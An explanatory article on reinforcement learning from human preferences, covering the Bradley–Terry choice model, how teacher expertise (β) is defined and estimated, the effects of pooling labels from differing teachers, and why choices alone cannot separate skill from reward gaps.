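# Inferring the expertise of human teachers in preference-based reinforcement learning

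## Learning a reward from human comparisons

Preference-based reinforcement learning trains an agent (such as a robot controller, a game-playing program or a language model) when nobody can write down exactly what it should maximise. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns by trial and error to collect a high score from a reward function, a formula that scores what it does. The formula is easy to write for a board game, where a win earns one point, but much harder for a walk that looks natural or a summary that is faithful to its source. People can often tell which of two attempts is better, even when they couldn't put a number on either or do the task themselves. The method therefore asks people for comparisons and fits a reward function to their answers. In work on language models, this is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

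The people who make the comparisons are called teachers. Some know the subject and some don't, and the same teacher may judge well on one kind of question and badly on another. The training algorithm receives only their choices. Inferring a teacher's expertise means using those choices, or other data that is easy to collect, to estimate how reliably the teacher's answers agree with the reward the agent is supposed to learn. Standard methods treat all answers as equally reliable.

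### The loop

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) set the pattern for later work. In one demonstration, the researchers taught a simulated robot called Hopper to do backflips, a behaviour for which they had no reward function.

The agent starts with an untrained policy (the rule that maps what it observes to what it does), so at first it acts aimlessly. A program cuts this behaviour into segments of one or two seconds and shows a teacher two of them as video clips. Each pair is called a query. The teacher picks the better clip, calls the two equal, or declines to compare them, in which case the program discards the pair. A neural network, the reward model, assigns a number to every moment of behaviour, and training adjusts it until the clips that teachers preferred tend to have the higher totals. An ordinary reinforcement learning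 algorithm then trains the agent to maximise those numbers as though they were the real reward. As the agent's behaviour changes, the program draws new pairs from it and the cycle repeats. Teaching the backflips took 900 queries and less than an hour of human time.

When Christiano and colleagues gathered all their comparisons at the start of training, instead of collecting fresh pairs as the agent learned, the reward model captured only part of the task. In the video game Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but never tried to score, so the same volley went on and on. To choose which pairs to show, they trained several reward models on different samples of the data and selected the pairs on which the models disagreed most, though on some tasks this did worse than picking pairs at random.

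With a language model, a query is a prompt and two responses. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) ran the loop on summaries of Reddit posts. They sent comparisons to their teachers in large batches and added a penalty that kept the trained model close to the initial model.

### The choice model and the loss

To get from choices to rewards one has to assume something about how people choose. The usual assumption is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952 that works much like the Elo ratings of chess players. Write Δr for the reward gap, the total reward of the first item minus that of the second. Then

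P(first preferred) = σ(β·Δr), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability and maps zero to 50%. The rationality parameter β sets how strongly a teacher's choices depend on the difference in reward between two options. A teacher with β = 0 guesses at random, and as β grows, the probability of choosing the option with the higher reward approaches 100%.

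| β | Better item chosen when Δr = 1 | Better item chosen when Δr = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 73% |
| 1 | 73% | 88% |
| 3 | 95% | 99.8% |

In this model, teachers err most often when the two items have similar rewards. Even a teacher with β = 3 picks the better item only 57% of the time when the rewards differ by 0.1.

The reward model takes the place of the true reward in the formula, usually with β fixed at 1, and training minimises the cross-entropy loss over all the answers:

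loss = −Σ [ μ₁ · ln P(first preferred) + μ₂ · ln P(second preferred) ]

Here μ₁ = 1 and μ₂ = 0 if the teacher chose the first item, μ₁ = 0 and μ₂ = 1 if the teacher chose the second, and both are 1/2 for a tie. When the model gives the first item a 73% chance of being chosen, the loss increases by 0.31 if the teacher chooses it and by 1.31 if the teacher chooses the second.

Suppose that many answers come in for one pair and a share p of them favour the first item. The loss is smallest when the predicted probability equals p, and turning the choice model round gives the gap that the reward model will learn:

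Δr = (1/β) · ln( p / (1 − p) )

Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (2023), in *Active Teacher Selection for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, use this formula to recover reward gaps from a teacher's choice rates. In practice most pairs get only one answer, and the network implicitly averages across similar pairs. The formula depends only on reward gaps, so adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change the predicted choice rates. This is harmless because the constant doesn't affect which behaviour scores highest.

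People sometimes make mistakes on easy questions, but under the logistic formula the chance of an error approaches zero as the reward gap grows. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that a teacher answers at random 10% of the time, which caps the predicted probability of any choice at 95%. They used the same 10% for every contractor.

### PEBBLE and the simulated teachers

Much of the later work on differing teachers builds on PEBBLE (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021), an algorithm designed to need fewer answers from the teacher. Before the first query, the agent explores on its own, with a bonus for reaching states unlike those it has already visited, so that the first clips show varied behaviour for the teacher to judge. PEBBLE also reuses past experience. The rewards stored with that experience go out of date whenever the reward model changes, so PEBBLE recomputes all of them after each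 change. On three simulated walking and running tasks, PEBBLE with 1,400 answers matched an agent trained directly on the true reward.

Those answers came from a script that always preferred the clip with the higher total true reward. Lee and colleagues also ran tests with human answers, including one in which a four-legged robot learned to wave a leg after 200 queries, but they gave those answers themselves.

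A scripted teacher's reward function is known, so the trained agent can be scored against it exactly. This isn't possible with human teachers, because nobody can look up a person's reward function. A script also answers immediately, which matters to someone who wants ten runs of every variant of an algorithm on every task. But experiments with a perfect script don't test how an algorithm handles imperfect teachers.

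Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, answered this with a benchmark of deliberately faulty scripts. These simulated teachers start from the perfect one and each departs from it in a single respect:

- Stoc draws its choices at random from the Bradley–Terry formula with β = 1.
- Mistake works out the right answer and then flips it 10% of the time, however large the gap.
- Myopic gives more weight to the end of a clip. The weight shrinks by a factor of 0.9 with each step back, so a moment ten steps before the end counts for about a third of the last one.
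- Skip throws out a query when neither clip shows much of the wanted behaviour, and Equal declares a tie when the gap is small.

PEBBLE did fairly well with the perfect teacher, with Skip and with Equal. PEBBLE and a version of the 2017 algorithm often did poorly with Stoc and Mistake, the teachers whose labels can be wrong. Lee and colleagues concluded that methods need to tolerate bad labels better. They also acknowledged that there may be no single scripted teacher that errs the way a real person does.

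The Myopic teacher has an infinite β, so its choices are never random, but it still picks the worse clip when that clip's ending is better by enough to outweigh what came before. A high β therefore means that choices closely follow *some* total, and we need a further assumption to treat that total as the reward we wanted.

### One β for everybody

The loss above sums over all the answers, regardless of who gave them. This is called pooling and is the usual practice. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai and colleagues (2022) trained an assistant at Anthropic on comparisons from crowdworkers. They dropped the comparisons in which the worker expressed only the weakest preference, and treated the rest as binary and equally weighted. The choice model has not changed since. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and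 Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, describes human feedback as noisy and varying between annotators, yet the standard reward model it presents has no parameter for the annotator. *The Expertise Problem* (Daniels-Koch and Freedman, 2022) objects that such methods in effect assume a single teacher while collecting answers from many.

With one teacher, the wrong β does little harm, since it scales every reward by the same factor and so doesn't change which behaviour is best. This no longer holds with several teachers, because the factor differs from one compared pair to the next.

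In a simple example, behaviours A, B and C have true rewards of 1, 2 and 0. An expert with β = 3 compares A with C, a true gap of 1, and chooses A 95% of the time. A novice with β = 0.5 compares B with C, a true gap of 2, and chooses B 73% of the time. A pooled model that uses β = 1 for both teachers fits both rates by adjusting only the rewards, which gives a gap of 3 between A and C and a gap of 1 between B and C. The model therefore ranks A above B, and an agent trained on it will choose A even though B has the higher true reward.

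Both teachers in the example preferred the better item more often than not. More answers of the same kind won't help, because the choice rates are already exact.

The fitted order is wrong because the expert and the novice saw different pairs. If each pair goes to either teacher with equal probability, the pooled choice rates are about 79% for A over C and 86% for B over C, and the fitted gaps are 1.3 and 1.9. The order is then right, though B's lead over A has shrunk from 1 to about 0.5. Pooling is therefore most harmful when the choice of teacher is correlated with the pairs being compared, which can happen without anyone planning it. Christiano and colleagues noticed that their contractors worked at uneven rates, which could concentrate the labels in narrow regions of the agent's behaviour. They list this, along with human error and inconsistency between contractors on the same run, among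 the possible reasons why human feedback on Atari games often did only as well as scripted feedback with 40% fewer labels.

In *Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Human Preferences*, Xue, An and colleagues (2023) deliberately tested the milder case, in which each annotator is equally likely to get any query. They trained PEBBLE on answers from 100 simulated annotators, with β drawn from 1, 5 and infinity, varying short-sightedness, and mistake rates of up to 20%. To reduce the harm from contradictory labels, they constrained the reward model so that such labels could not make its outputs fluctuate widely. This recovered much of the performance that PEBBLE had lost, without distinguishing between annotators. The result supports more robust ways of pooling labels, at least when queries are assigned at random.

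If the two β values in the example were known, dividing by them would recover the true gaps of 1 (3 / 3) and 2 (1 / 0.5). But the algorithm doesn't have those values, and it cannot separate β from the size of the gap using a teacher's choices alone.

### How much real teachers disagreed

To support the same criticism, Freedman and colleagues state that annotators and researchers disagreed 23% to 37% of the time in three early language-model projects. These figures don't all measure the same thing.

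The 23% comes from Stiennon and colleagues, whose labellers agreed with the researchers on 77% of comparisons, give or take 2 points. The 37% comes from Bai and colleagues, who found about 63% agreement between Anthropic researchers and crowdworkers on about 320 examples, though they suspected the sample was poor. Guessing would give 50% agreement. For the remaining project, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports how often labellers agreed with each other, which doesn't directly measure their agreement with researchers. The rate was 73% among those who produced the training data and 77% among a separate group.

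Some of the gap between 23% and 37% probably comes from how the teams managed their teachers. In an earlier OpenAI project, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues had labellers pick the best of four texts. Authors and labellers agreed only 44% of the time on a sentiment task and 38% on summaries, where guessing would give 25%. In response, Stiennon and colleagues trained labellers on a shared set of comparisons, kept only those who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough, answered questions in a chat room and dismissed the weakest performers. Bai and colleagues instead spot-checked how well their workers wrote, on the theory that good writers would be good judges, and didn't filter anyone by agreement. The tasks also differed, so the comparison is loose.

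These percentages are not the labellers' error rates, because the researchers also disagreed with one another. In the summarisation project, the researchers agreed among themselves on only 73% of comparisons, give or take 4 points, which is no better than their agreement with the labellers. Their agreement rose to about 95% when they discussed the comparisons first. Agreement between labellers and researchers also varied with proficiency and difficulty, from about 65% for the least proficient labellers on the hardest pairs to about 85% for the most proficient on the easiest. Later datasets show a similar spread. *RMB* (2024), a benchmark for reward models that used students as annotators, reports 70% agreement between annotators on helpfulness and 86% on harmlessness. *HREF* (2024), a test of instruction following, reports average human agreement of 67%.

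There is also some evidence that pooling labellers' answers works even when some labellers are less reliable than others. Bai and colleagues found that their largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did, although they had trained it to predict the crowdworkers' choices. Stiennon and colleagues could raise agreement with researchers from 72% to 77% by taking the majority answer of three labellers, but they usually collected one answer per pair so that they could cover more pairs. When they left out the labellers with the lowest agreement rates, the reward model did not improve.

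## What a teacher's expertise means

Agreement with researchers is only one possible measure of how good a teacher is. The word "expertise" can refer to at least four properties, and a teacher can have one and lack another.

### Four notions

Consistency is how often a teacher gives the same answer when a query is repeated. Measuring it doesn't require knowing the right answer. If the teacher picks the first item with probability p each time, independently of earlier answers, the chance that two answers match is p² + (1 − p)².

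Accuracy is how often the teacher picks the item with the higher reward, measured by a reward function that everyone accepts as the standard. It depends on both the queries and the teacher.

A teacher whose competence is limited to one domain answers one kind of query accurately. In *Expertise Trees Resolve Knowledge Limitations in Collective Decision-Making*, Abels, Lenaerts and colleagues (2023) model expert advisers this way by dividing the space of problems into regions of differing expertise.

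Signed alignment is whether the teacher leans towards the better item or the worse one. A teacher who misreads the instructions and chooses the worse response every time has negative expertise. The choice model represents negative expertise as a β below zero, which makes the teacher more likely to pick the worse item as the gap in quality between the two items grows.

Here is how five teachers would do if every query had a reward gap of 1:

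| Teacher | β | Self-agreement | Better item chosen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expert | 3 | 91% | 95% |
| Generalist | 1 | 61% | 73% |
| Specialist | 3 on half the queries, 0 on the rest | 70% | 73% |
| Guesser | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| Reversed teacher | −3 | 91% | 5% |

The generalist and the specialist are equally accurate overall, but the specialist would be more useful if she were sent only the half of the queries that she understands. The reversed teacher is as consistent as the expert and would be just as useful to anyone who knew to reverse the answers.

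Liu and colleagues list expertise, attention, values and consistency as ways in which annotators differ. According to their survey, the usual model represents these differences with one β for each annotator, which can be any real number. They call this restrictive because the same person may be reliable on some prompts and much less reliable on others. Some newer models let β depend on the type of prompt or on facts about the annotator's background.

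### The β-function

Daniels-Koch and Freedman had already made β depend on the query in 2022. They define expertise as a teacher's ability to assess a trajectory reliably "according to their underlying preferences". Each teacher has a β-function, which takes the two trajectories in a query, x₁ and x₂, and returns a rationality parameter for that pair:

P(first preferred) = σ( β(x₁, x₂) · Δr )

For their simulated teachers they needed a β-function that is high in one region and low elsewhere, and they chose a Gaussian, the bell-shaped curve. A function g first reduces each trajectory to a few numbers, such as speed or position. The teacher's speciality has a centre c, which is a point in the space of *pairs* of trajectories, a width set by b, and a height a. The paper prints the formula as

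β(x₁, x₂) = a · exp( ‖b([g(x₁), g(x₂)] − c)‖² )

This almost certainly lacks a minus sign. As printed, β is lowest at the centre, where it equals a, and grows without limit as the query moves away from it, so all teachers would be at their worst in their own speciality. The text also describes queries on which every teacher has a low β because the queries lie outside everyone's domain, which the printed formula can't produce. The version that fits the text is

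β(x₁, x₂) = a · exp( −‖b([g(x₁), g(x₂)] − c)‖² )

Suppose that g records only a robot's speed, on a scale from 0 to 1. One teacher specialises in slow movement, with centre (0.25, 0.25), and another in fast movement, with centre (0.75, 0.75). Let b = 4 and a = 1. For two slow clips with speeds 0.2 and 0.3, the first teacher has β = 0.92 and the second has a β of practically zero. Now pair a slow clip (0.25) with a fast one (0.75). Both teachers have β = 0.018, so even if one clip is better by 10 units of reward, each of them will pick it only 55% of the time. (With the sign as printed, both would have a β of about 55 on this pair and would almost never be wrong.)

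Daniels-Koch and Freedman call such pairs inter-domain queries. Each clip is familiar to some teacher, but no teacher can compare the two. Adding specialists along the scale doesn't help by itself, since each one also judges well only when both clips are near the same centre. Daniels-Koch and Freedman set the widths so that any pair of similar trajectories has a teacher reliable enough for training to succeed, but they didn't do the same for mixed pairs.

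They cite a real case of specialised teachers, the summarisation project of Stiennon and colleagues, in which some labellers learned to judge summaries of Reddit posts and others learned to judge summaries of CNN news. When teachers compare two responses from a language model, both usually answer the same prompt, so the responses are less likely to belong to different fields than two robot clips are to show different speeds.

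The general definition lets β take any real value, including negative ones. The Gaussian with a = 1 always lies between 0 and 1, so the simulated teachers in the paper range from fairly reliable to guessing, and none tends to prefer the worse option.

The "expertise problem" is to choose teachers and queries so that the trained agent does as well as possible under the ground-truth reward, without access to the β-functions. In their simulation, Daniels-Koch and Freedman gave the algorithm the β-functions so that it could always pick the best teacher. They say this won't be feasible with real people, because a person's expertise is "implicit in the human decision-making process and not directly accessible to the algorithm". They propose estimating it either by looking at how a teacher's answers vary across similar queries or by training a neural network model of expertise alongside the reward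 model. They say a preliminary investigation suggested this would be challenging, and their reported experiments include neither method.

### Whose preferences count

The definition of expertise and the scoring rule don't quite match. Daniels-Koch and Freedman define expertise by the teacher's own preferences, but their choice model uses a single reward r for all teachers, and they score the agent against that same r. This makes no difference in the simulation, because all the scripted teachers share the same reward, but real teachers may have different preferences.

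Write rᵢ for the reward that teacher i personally cares about and βᵢ for how reliably the teacher acts on it. The teacher's choices follow σ(βᵢ·Δrᵢ). To describe the same choices with the shared reward r, we need

β = βᵢ · Δrᵢ / Δr

On a query where the shared reward is 1 higher for the first item and the teacher's own reward is 2 higher for the second, a teacher with βᵢ = 1.5 picks the second item 95% of the time. By the definition, this teacher is an expert, but under the shared reward the same teacher has β = −3 and counts as reversed. If β can take any value on any query, it can reproduce any choice rate short of complete certainty wherever the shared reward differs between the two items. A β-function can therefore represent either a difference in taste or a difference in skill, and we can't tell which from its values alone.

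Later authors have used the personal sense too. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* adjusts the Bradley–Terry model for how well an annotator's answers are likely to match their *own* true values or preferences. This definition has the advantage of not calling people wrong for wanting something different, but it assumes that they have a preference to match. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that some annotations express stable preferences, some express weak preferences that depend on context, and some come from people who had no preference about the pair. In the last case, the personal definition can't classify an answer as reliable or unreliable, but the answer still enters the training data.

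### Some hard cases

A teacher who always picks the longer response has 100% self-agreement, which is the highest possible expertise if we measure it by consistency alone. If the longer response is better 60% of the time, the teacher's accuracy is 60%, because the teacher is always right on those queries and always wrong on the rest. A β-function would assign a large positive value where the longer response is better and a large negative value elsewhere, even though the teacher only ever compares lengths. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists verbosity bias among common sources of error in preference data and recommends evaluations that control for length.

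The β-function best describes the specialist who guesses outside her field. Inside her field, her labels match the standard and stay the same when a query is repeated, but outside it they split evenly and change from one occasion to the next. She is an expert in the domain-limited sense, which an overall accuracy score doesn't show. However, people who don't know the answer may not guess at random. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* also describes a confidence bias, in which annotators prefer a fluent wrong answer. A specialist who relies on fluency outside her field will be consistent there too, and if the better-written answers tend to be the worse ones, her accuracy there will drop below 50%.

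An expert's answers look like guesses when the two options are nearly tied. At a gap of 0.1, an expert with β = 3 is right 57% of the time and gives the same answer again only 51% of the time. A novice with β = 0.5 is more accurate and more consistent than that if all the gaps are 2. Of the three measures, only β ranks the expert higher, because it takes the size of the gap into account. Near ties are common in practice. For *Beyond the Binary*, Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024) drew 150 response pairs from six preference datasets, and their annotators classified the two responses as paraphrases of each other in 26 of the pairs. An expert's labels on such pairs should look random, but the errors do almost no harm because the two responses are about equally good.

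A careless worker may know the subject well. Suppose he has β = 3 when he reads the query but clicks at random on 40% of queries. He will pick the better item 77% of the time when the gap is 1. An attentive novice with β = 1.2 would score the same, so accuracy on these queries can't separate the two. On easy queries with a gap of 3, the novice improves to 97% while the careless worker stays at 80%. He makes errors even when the answer is obvious, as does the benchmark's Mistake script. He is an expert by ability but mediocre by consistency or accuracy, and no single β fits him on both easy and hard queries. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) classifies lapses of attention as noise, along with errors caused by unclear guidelines, and recommends finding and correcting the mistakes or improving the task. Attention can also vary within a day, so a score from the morning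 may not hold in the afternoon.

### What the teacher believes about the agent

A teacher can know the subject, pay attention and want the right outcome, and still give a harmful label because of a wrong belief about what the agent can do. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh et al., 2025) illustrates this with a car that can take a short road along the edge of a cliff or a longer road away from the edge. The short road is better for a perfect driver, but if the car will still make steering errors after training, a label in favour of the short road can lead it to drive off the cliff.

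They also give a version with numbers. A safe action earns 0, while a risky action leads to a second decision between moves worth +10 and −10. The clip the teacher sees ends before the second decision. A teacher who would always take the +10 may assume that the agent will too and prefer the risky clip. But if the agent will take the −10 move more than half the time, the safe action is better.

In the ordinary choice model, the teacher compares the rewards earned in the two clips. Dandekar and colleagues replace these with a quantity that includes what might happen next. Reinforcement learning researchers call it the advantage of an action, which is how much better the action is than what a given policy would do on average from the same point. In the new model, the teacher computes the advantage for an *imagined* policy, namely the one the teacher expects the agent to have after training:

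P(first preferred) = σ( α · (A₁ − A₂) )

Here A₁ and A₂ are the total advantages of the two clips under the imagined policy, with later moments discounted, and α has the same role as β. When α is large, the teacher's choices closely follow those beliefs, whether or not the beliefs are right.

On this account, the ideal belief is the one that leads to labels that train the best agent. If the agent can learn anything and has unlimited, noise-free labels, the teacher should assume perfect behaviour. Otherwise a more modest belief may be better, but working out which one could require knowledge that no teacher has. Dandekar and colleagues prove a limit on the harm from misjudged action values in a simplified setting, where teachers compare single actions without noise and the trained agent obeys every label. If the teacher misjudges the value of one action by δ, the agent's expected return falls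 by at most δ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, this is 10δ. If the teacher misjudges several actions, the bound uses the largest δ.

To test a less restricted case, they simulated an agent that crossed a grid with two cliffs and a goal, moving at random a fixed share of the time. A simulated teacher labelled the data using a correct or incorrect assumption about that share. When the agent made no random moves, labels from a teacher who knew this led to an average return of 7.9, compared with 1.7 when the teacher expected 30% random moves. When the agent moved at random half the time, the correct assumption led to a return of −7.4, compared with −8.5 when the teacher assumed no random moves. The correct assumption gave the highest return at three of the four levels of randomness. The exception was 10%, where assuming no random moves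 led to a return of 3.1, compared with 1.5 for the correct assumption.

Dandekar and colleagues also tested whether real people's labels depend on their beliefs about the agent. They showed one group of online participants a video of a simulated car driving well and another group a video of it drifting across lanes and crashing. A third group saw no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips, each pairing faster driving with more cautious driving, all of it legal. After attention checks and balancing, each group had 46 people. The group that saw the crash video chose the cautious clips more often than the group that saw the good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, neither group differed significantly from the group that saw no video, and the analysis used only the answers participants were most confident in. The study is decent evidence that beliefs about the agent can affect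 labels, but the evidence that wrong beliefs harm the trained agent comes from the grid simulation.

The videos didn't change how well the participants understood driving, but an algorithm that estimated expertise from their labels could still rate one group as more expert than the other, depending on how well the agent eventually drove. Teachers misinformed in this way are consistent, and they are accurate where the agent's limits don't matter. Their errors occur mostly on pairs that trade speed or gain against risk, where β comes out negative. Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling such teachers about the agent and showing them its current behaviour as training goes on, either of which would make more sense than giving their answers less weight.

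### Skill and taste

A teacher with different values is the hardest case for any expertise score. Such a teacher is consistent, and is an expert by Daniels-Koch and Freedman's definition. But when measured against someone else's reward, the teacher looks incompetent or reversed, with errors that always fall on the same topics.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies hidden context, which is any information that affects people's answers but that the reward model doesn't receive. Examples include the instructions an annotator followed, random lapses of judgment and, when the data combines answers from many people, the annotator's identity. The framework therefore puts skill and taste in the same category.

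In their main example, a company trains a chatbot to help high school students with college admissions and asks its customers which responses they prefer. Most customers come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students. Suppose these customers make up 80% of the total and each lose 1 unit of value from hearing about the grant, while the other 20% each gain 10. On average, mentioning the grant is worth 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 units. But 80% of customers prefer responses that omit it, so the reward model gives mentioning the grant a reward of ln(0.2/0.8), or about −1.4, relative to omitting it.

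Suppose we add an expertise score for each customer. Every student in the example answered correctly about what he or she wanted, but the low-income students disagree with the learned reward whenever the grant comes up, so they get a negative β on those queries. If the algorithm gives less weight to teachers with low expertise, it discards the 20% of answers that favoured the grant. Worse, if it treats a negative β as a sign that the teacher's answers are reversed, it counts those students' support for the grant as opposition to it.

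Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, a standard reward model ranks options by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average probability of beating the others. The ranking depends on how often people prefer an option and largely ignores how much they care. That hurts the low-income students, though they point out that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous too. They also show that hidden context is harmless if it adds the same kind of random error to every option, because the learned ranking then matches the ranking by average value. Ordinary slips of judgment can come close to this, whereas differences in taste usually favour particular options.

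The researchers then tried to detect hidden context in the conversations that Bai and colleagues had collected, in which some comparisons were about helpfulness and others about harmlessness. Their reward model learned a range of possible scores for each response instead of a single score, and they used these ranges to compute the share of variation in scores that the visible text explains. For one version of the model, this share was 0.89 for the helpfulness data alone, 0.77 for the harmlessness data alone and 0.53 for the two combined. The model had detected the conflict without any data on which instructions applied to which pair. However, a low share only indicates that something hidden affects the answers, and careless teachers could also lower it.

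The same experiment shows that an expertise score can be badly wrong when teachers follow different instructions. A reward model trained only on the harmlessness labels agreed with people's helpfulness choices 49.5% of the time, no better than chance. If we used those helpfulness choices to score a worker who had faithfully followed the harmlessness instructions, we'd probably conclude that the worker was guessing.

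*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) sorted the disagreements in human-labelled preference datasets into ten categories. Most of the disagreements came from factors such as underspecified prompts or differences in response style, which goes against the common assumption that disagreement is simply noise. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) adds that the way developers combine conflicting answers determines which interpretations the trained system can still learn. These findings count against treating a teacher's overall rate of disagreement as an error rate.

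One alternative is to let teachers have different rewards. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) uses a few answers from each person to infer a hidden variable representing that person's tastes, which the reward model takes as an extra input. The paper distinguishes preferences that differ but may each be rational from inconsistent answers. In its example, some users want detailed responses and others want concise ones. If the groups are the same size, a single model fitted to everyone's answers gives both kinds of response the same reward, so users in both groups appear to be guessing even though their answers are consistent. The personalised model can fit both groups, but if it is flexible enough, it could make the opposite error and treat a factual mistake as a matter of taste.

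Those who want to estimate expertise can reasonably reply that some tasks do have a shared standard. If someone asks for the capital of France and the responses are Paris and London, a teacher who picks London has made a mistake rather than expressed different values. Padmakumar and colleagues contrast this with a question about the best season of the year, to which autumn and summer are both reasonable answers. They asked three annotators to estimate how many people out of ten would prefer each response in their 150 pairs, and compared a widely used reward model with these estimates. The correlation was 0.80 for prompts with a single correct answer and 0.57 for prompts with several. The sample is small, but the result suggests that a single reward works better where the answer isn't a matter of taste. Only 44 of the 150 prompts had a single correct answer, so the reply applies to a minority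 of cases in general conversation. It applies to far more in robot control, where a designer can often say what counts as success even if they can't write it as a formula.

Whether there is a shared standard also depends on why the developer is asking people at all. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three purposes:

- Annotators may *extend* the designers' judgment to cases that the designers have no time for. The right answer is then whatever the designers would have said, and it makes sense to test annotators against the designers' own labels.
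- They may supply *evidence*. If the evidence is about a fact, such as whether a response is true, knowledge matters and disagreement suggests error. If it is about what a community finds offensive, the spread of opinion is itself the thing to be measured.
- They may have *authority* to decide how the system should behave, as representatives of the public. Coyne thinks that a lone annotator could hardly have such authority, but that a random or representative group could.

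An accuracy score suits the first purpose and the factual kind of evidence. When annotators represent a population, selecting them for agreement with each other would make the sample less representative. Liu and colleagues raise the same issue as a statistical question of whether the goal is an average reward, a reward for each subgroup, a reward for each person or some robust compromise. A β for each teacher has a clear meaning only after someone has chosen among these goals.

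Many queries mix questions of fact with questions of taste, so Coyne recommends dividing annotation into separate parts. For instance, a query about two pieces of medical advice could ask separately which one is correct and which one has the better tone. The developer could then estimate expertise from the answers about correctness, and not from disagreements about tone.

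## Why choices alone do not reveal expertise

Even when everyone accepts the same standard, a teacher's choices depend on both the teacher's reliability and the difference in reward between the two items, and both are unknown. How well an algorithm can separate these factors depends on how many teachers there are, which pairs they compare, and how freely expertise may vary from one query to the next.

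### One teacher

In the choice model, β and Δr appear only as a product. A teacher with β = 1 who compares two items with Δr = 2 picks the better one with probability σ(1 × 2), or 88%. A teacher with β = 2 and Δr = 1 also picks the better one 88% of the time. Repeating the query a million times would give a very precise estimate of this probability, but any β and Δr whose product is 2 would still fit it.

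Observing a teacher's choices on more pairs doesn't reveal β either. The log-odds of a choice, ln(p / (1 − p)), equal β·Δr, so one teacher's log-odds on many pairs give the *relative* sizes of the reward gaps. They might show that B's lead over C is twice A's lead over C. But doubling β and halving every reward leaves all the log-odds the same.

If we assume that the teacher picks the better item more often than not, the choice rate gives the teacher's accuracy on that pair, which is 88%. But a skilled teacher facing a close call and a weaker teacher facing an easy one could both produce that rate, so we can't use it to predict how the teacher would do on a different pair.

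An unknown reward scale does little harm with a single teacher unless something else in the training has a fixed scale. Liu and colleagues describe the usual objective for language models as the expected reward minus τ times a measure of how far the trained model has moved from a reference model. If the reference model gives two responses equal probability, the best policy under this objective picks the better one with probability σ(Δr/τ), where Δr is the difference in their rewards. With a true gap of 1 and τ = 1, that is 73%. If the labels came from a teacher with β = 3 and the reward model assumed β = 1, the learned gap is 3 and the probability rises to 95%. The trained model then moves much further from the reference model than the developer intended, only because the teacher was more expert than the reward model assumed. The same problem arises when a developer adds a hand-written penalty,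 such as one for a robot's energy use, to a learned reward.

### Several teachers on the same pair

Now let two teachers answer the same query many times. The first picks the first item 88% of the time and the second picks it 62% of the time, so their log-odds are 2 and 0.5. Both faced the same gap, which cancels when we divide:

β₁ / β₂ = (β₁·Δr) / (β₂·Δr) = 2 / 0.5 = 4

The first teacher's rationality parameter, β, is four times the second's. *Relatively Rational*, a 2024 workshop paper, makes the general point that if teachers have the same rewards, their choices determine the ratios of their β values without any calibration data.

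The ratio is all that the choices determine. Each row of this table predicts exactly the same answers:

| β₁ | β₂ | Δr |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 2 |
| −2 | −0.5 | −1 |

In the last row the second item is better and both teachers are reversed.

Algorithms that estimate β and the rewards together therefore fix the scale of the rewards by convention. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) rescales the rewards so that their root-mean-square is 1 and adjusts every β to compensate. If every β were lower on a new batch of data, the teachers might have become less reliable, or the new items might be more alike.

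Even the ratio of the two teachers' log-odds can be hard to estimate. With 100 answers from the weaker teacher, an estimated log-odds of 0.5 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.1 to 0.9. If we knew that the stronger teacher's log-odds were exactly 2, the ratio could still be anywhere from roughly 2 to 20. On a pair with equal rewards, both teachers' log-odds are zero, so the ratio is undefined.

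Testing whether the two teachers share a reward also takes a second pair, because some ratio always fits a single pair. If the log-odds on the second pair are 1 and 0.25, the ratio is 4 again, so a shared reward still fits. If they are 1 and −0.5, the ratio is −2, and no shared reward fits both pairs if each teacher's β is constant.

### Several teachers on different pairs

Teachers often don't see the same pairs. In the earlier example of behaviours A, B and C, with true rewards of 1, 2 and 0, the expert (β₁ = 3) compared only A with C and the novice (β₂ = 0.5) compared only B with C. Their log-odds were 3 and 1, so A's reward exceeds C's by 3/β₁ and B's exceeds C's by 1/β₂. B is ahead of A whenever β₁/β₂ is greater than 3. The true ratio is 6, but a ratio of 2 fits the answers equally well and puts A ahead of B. Any estimate of the ratio above 3 would give the right order, but these data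 can't provide an estimate.

One extra comparison is enough to separate expertise from differences in reward. If the novice also compares A with C, the novice's log-odds are 0.5, while the expert's are 3. The ratio of the expert's expertise to the novice's is therefore 6, and B's lead over C is twice A's lead over C.

The teachers don't even need to compare the same pair. Suppose the expert prefers A to C and B to A, with log-odds of 3 each time. The expert's log-odds for B over C must then be 3 + 3 = 6. The novice's log-odds for B over C are 1, so the ratio is again 6. We can compute this ratio because the expert's two comparisons and the novice's one form a closed loop.

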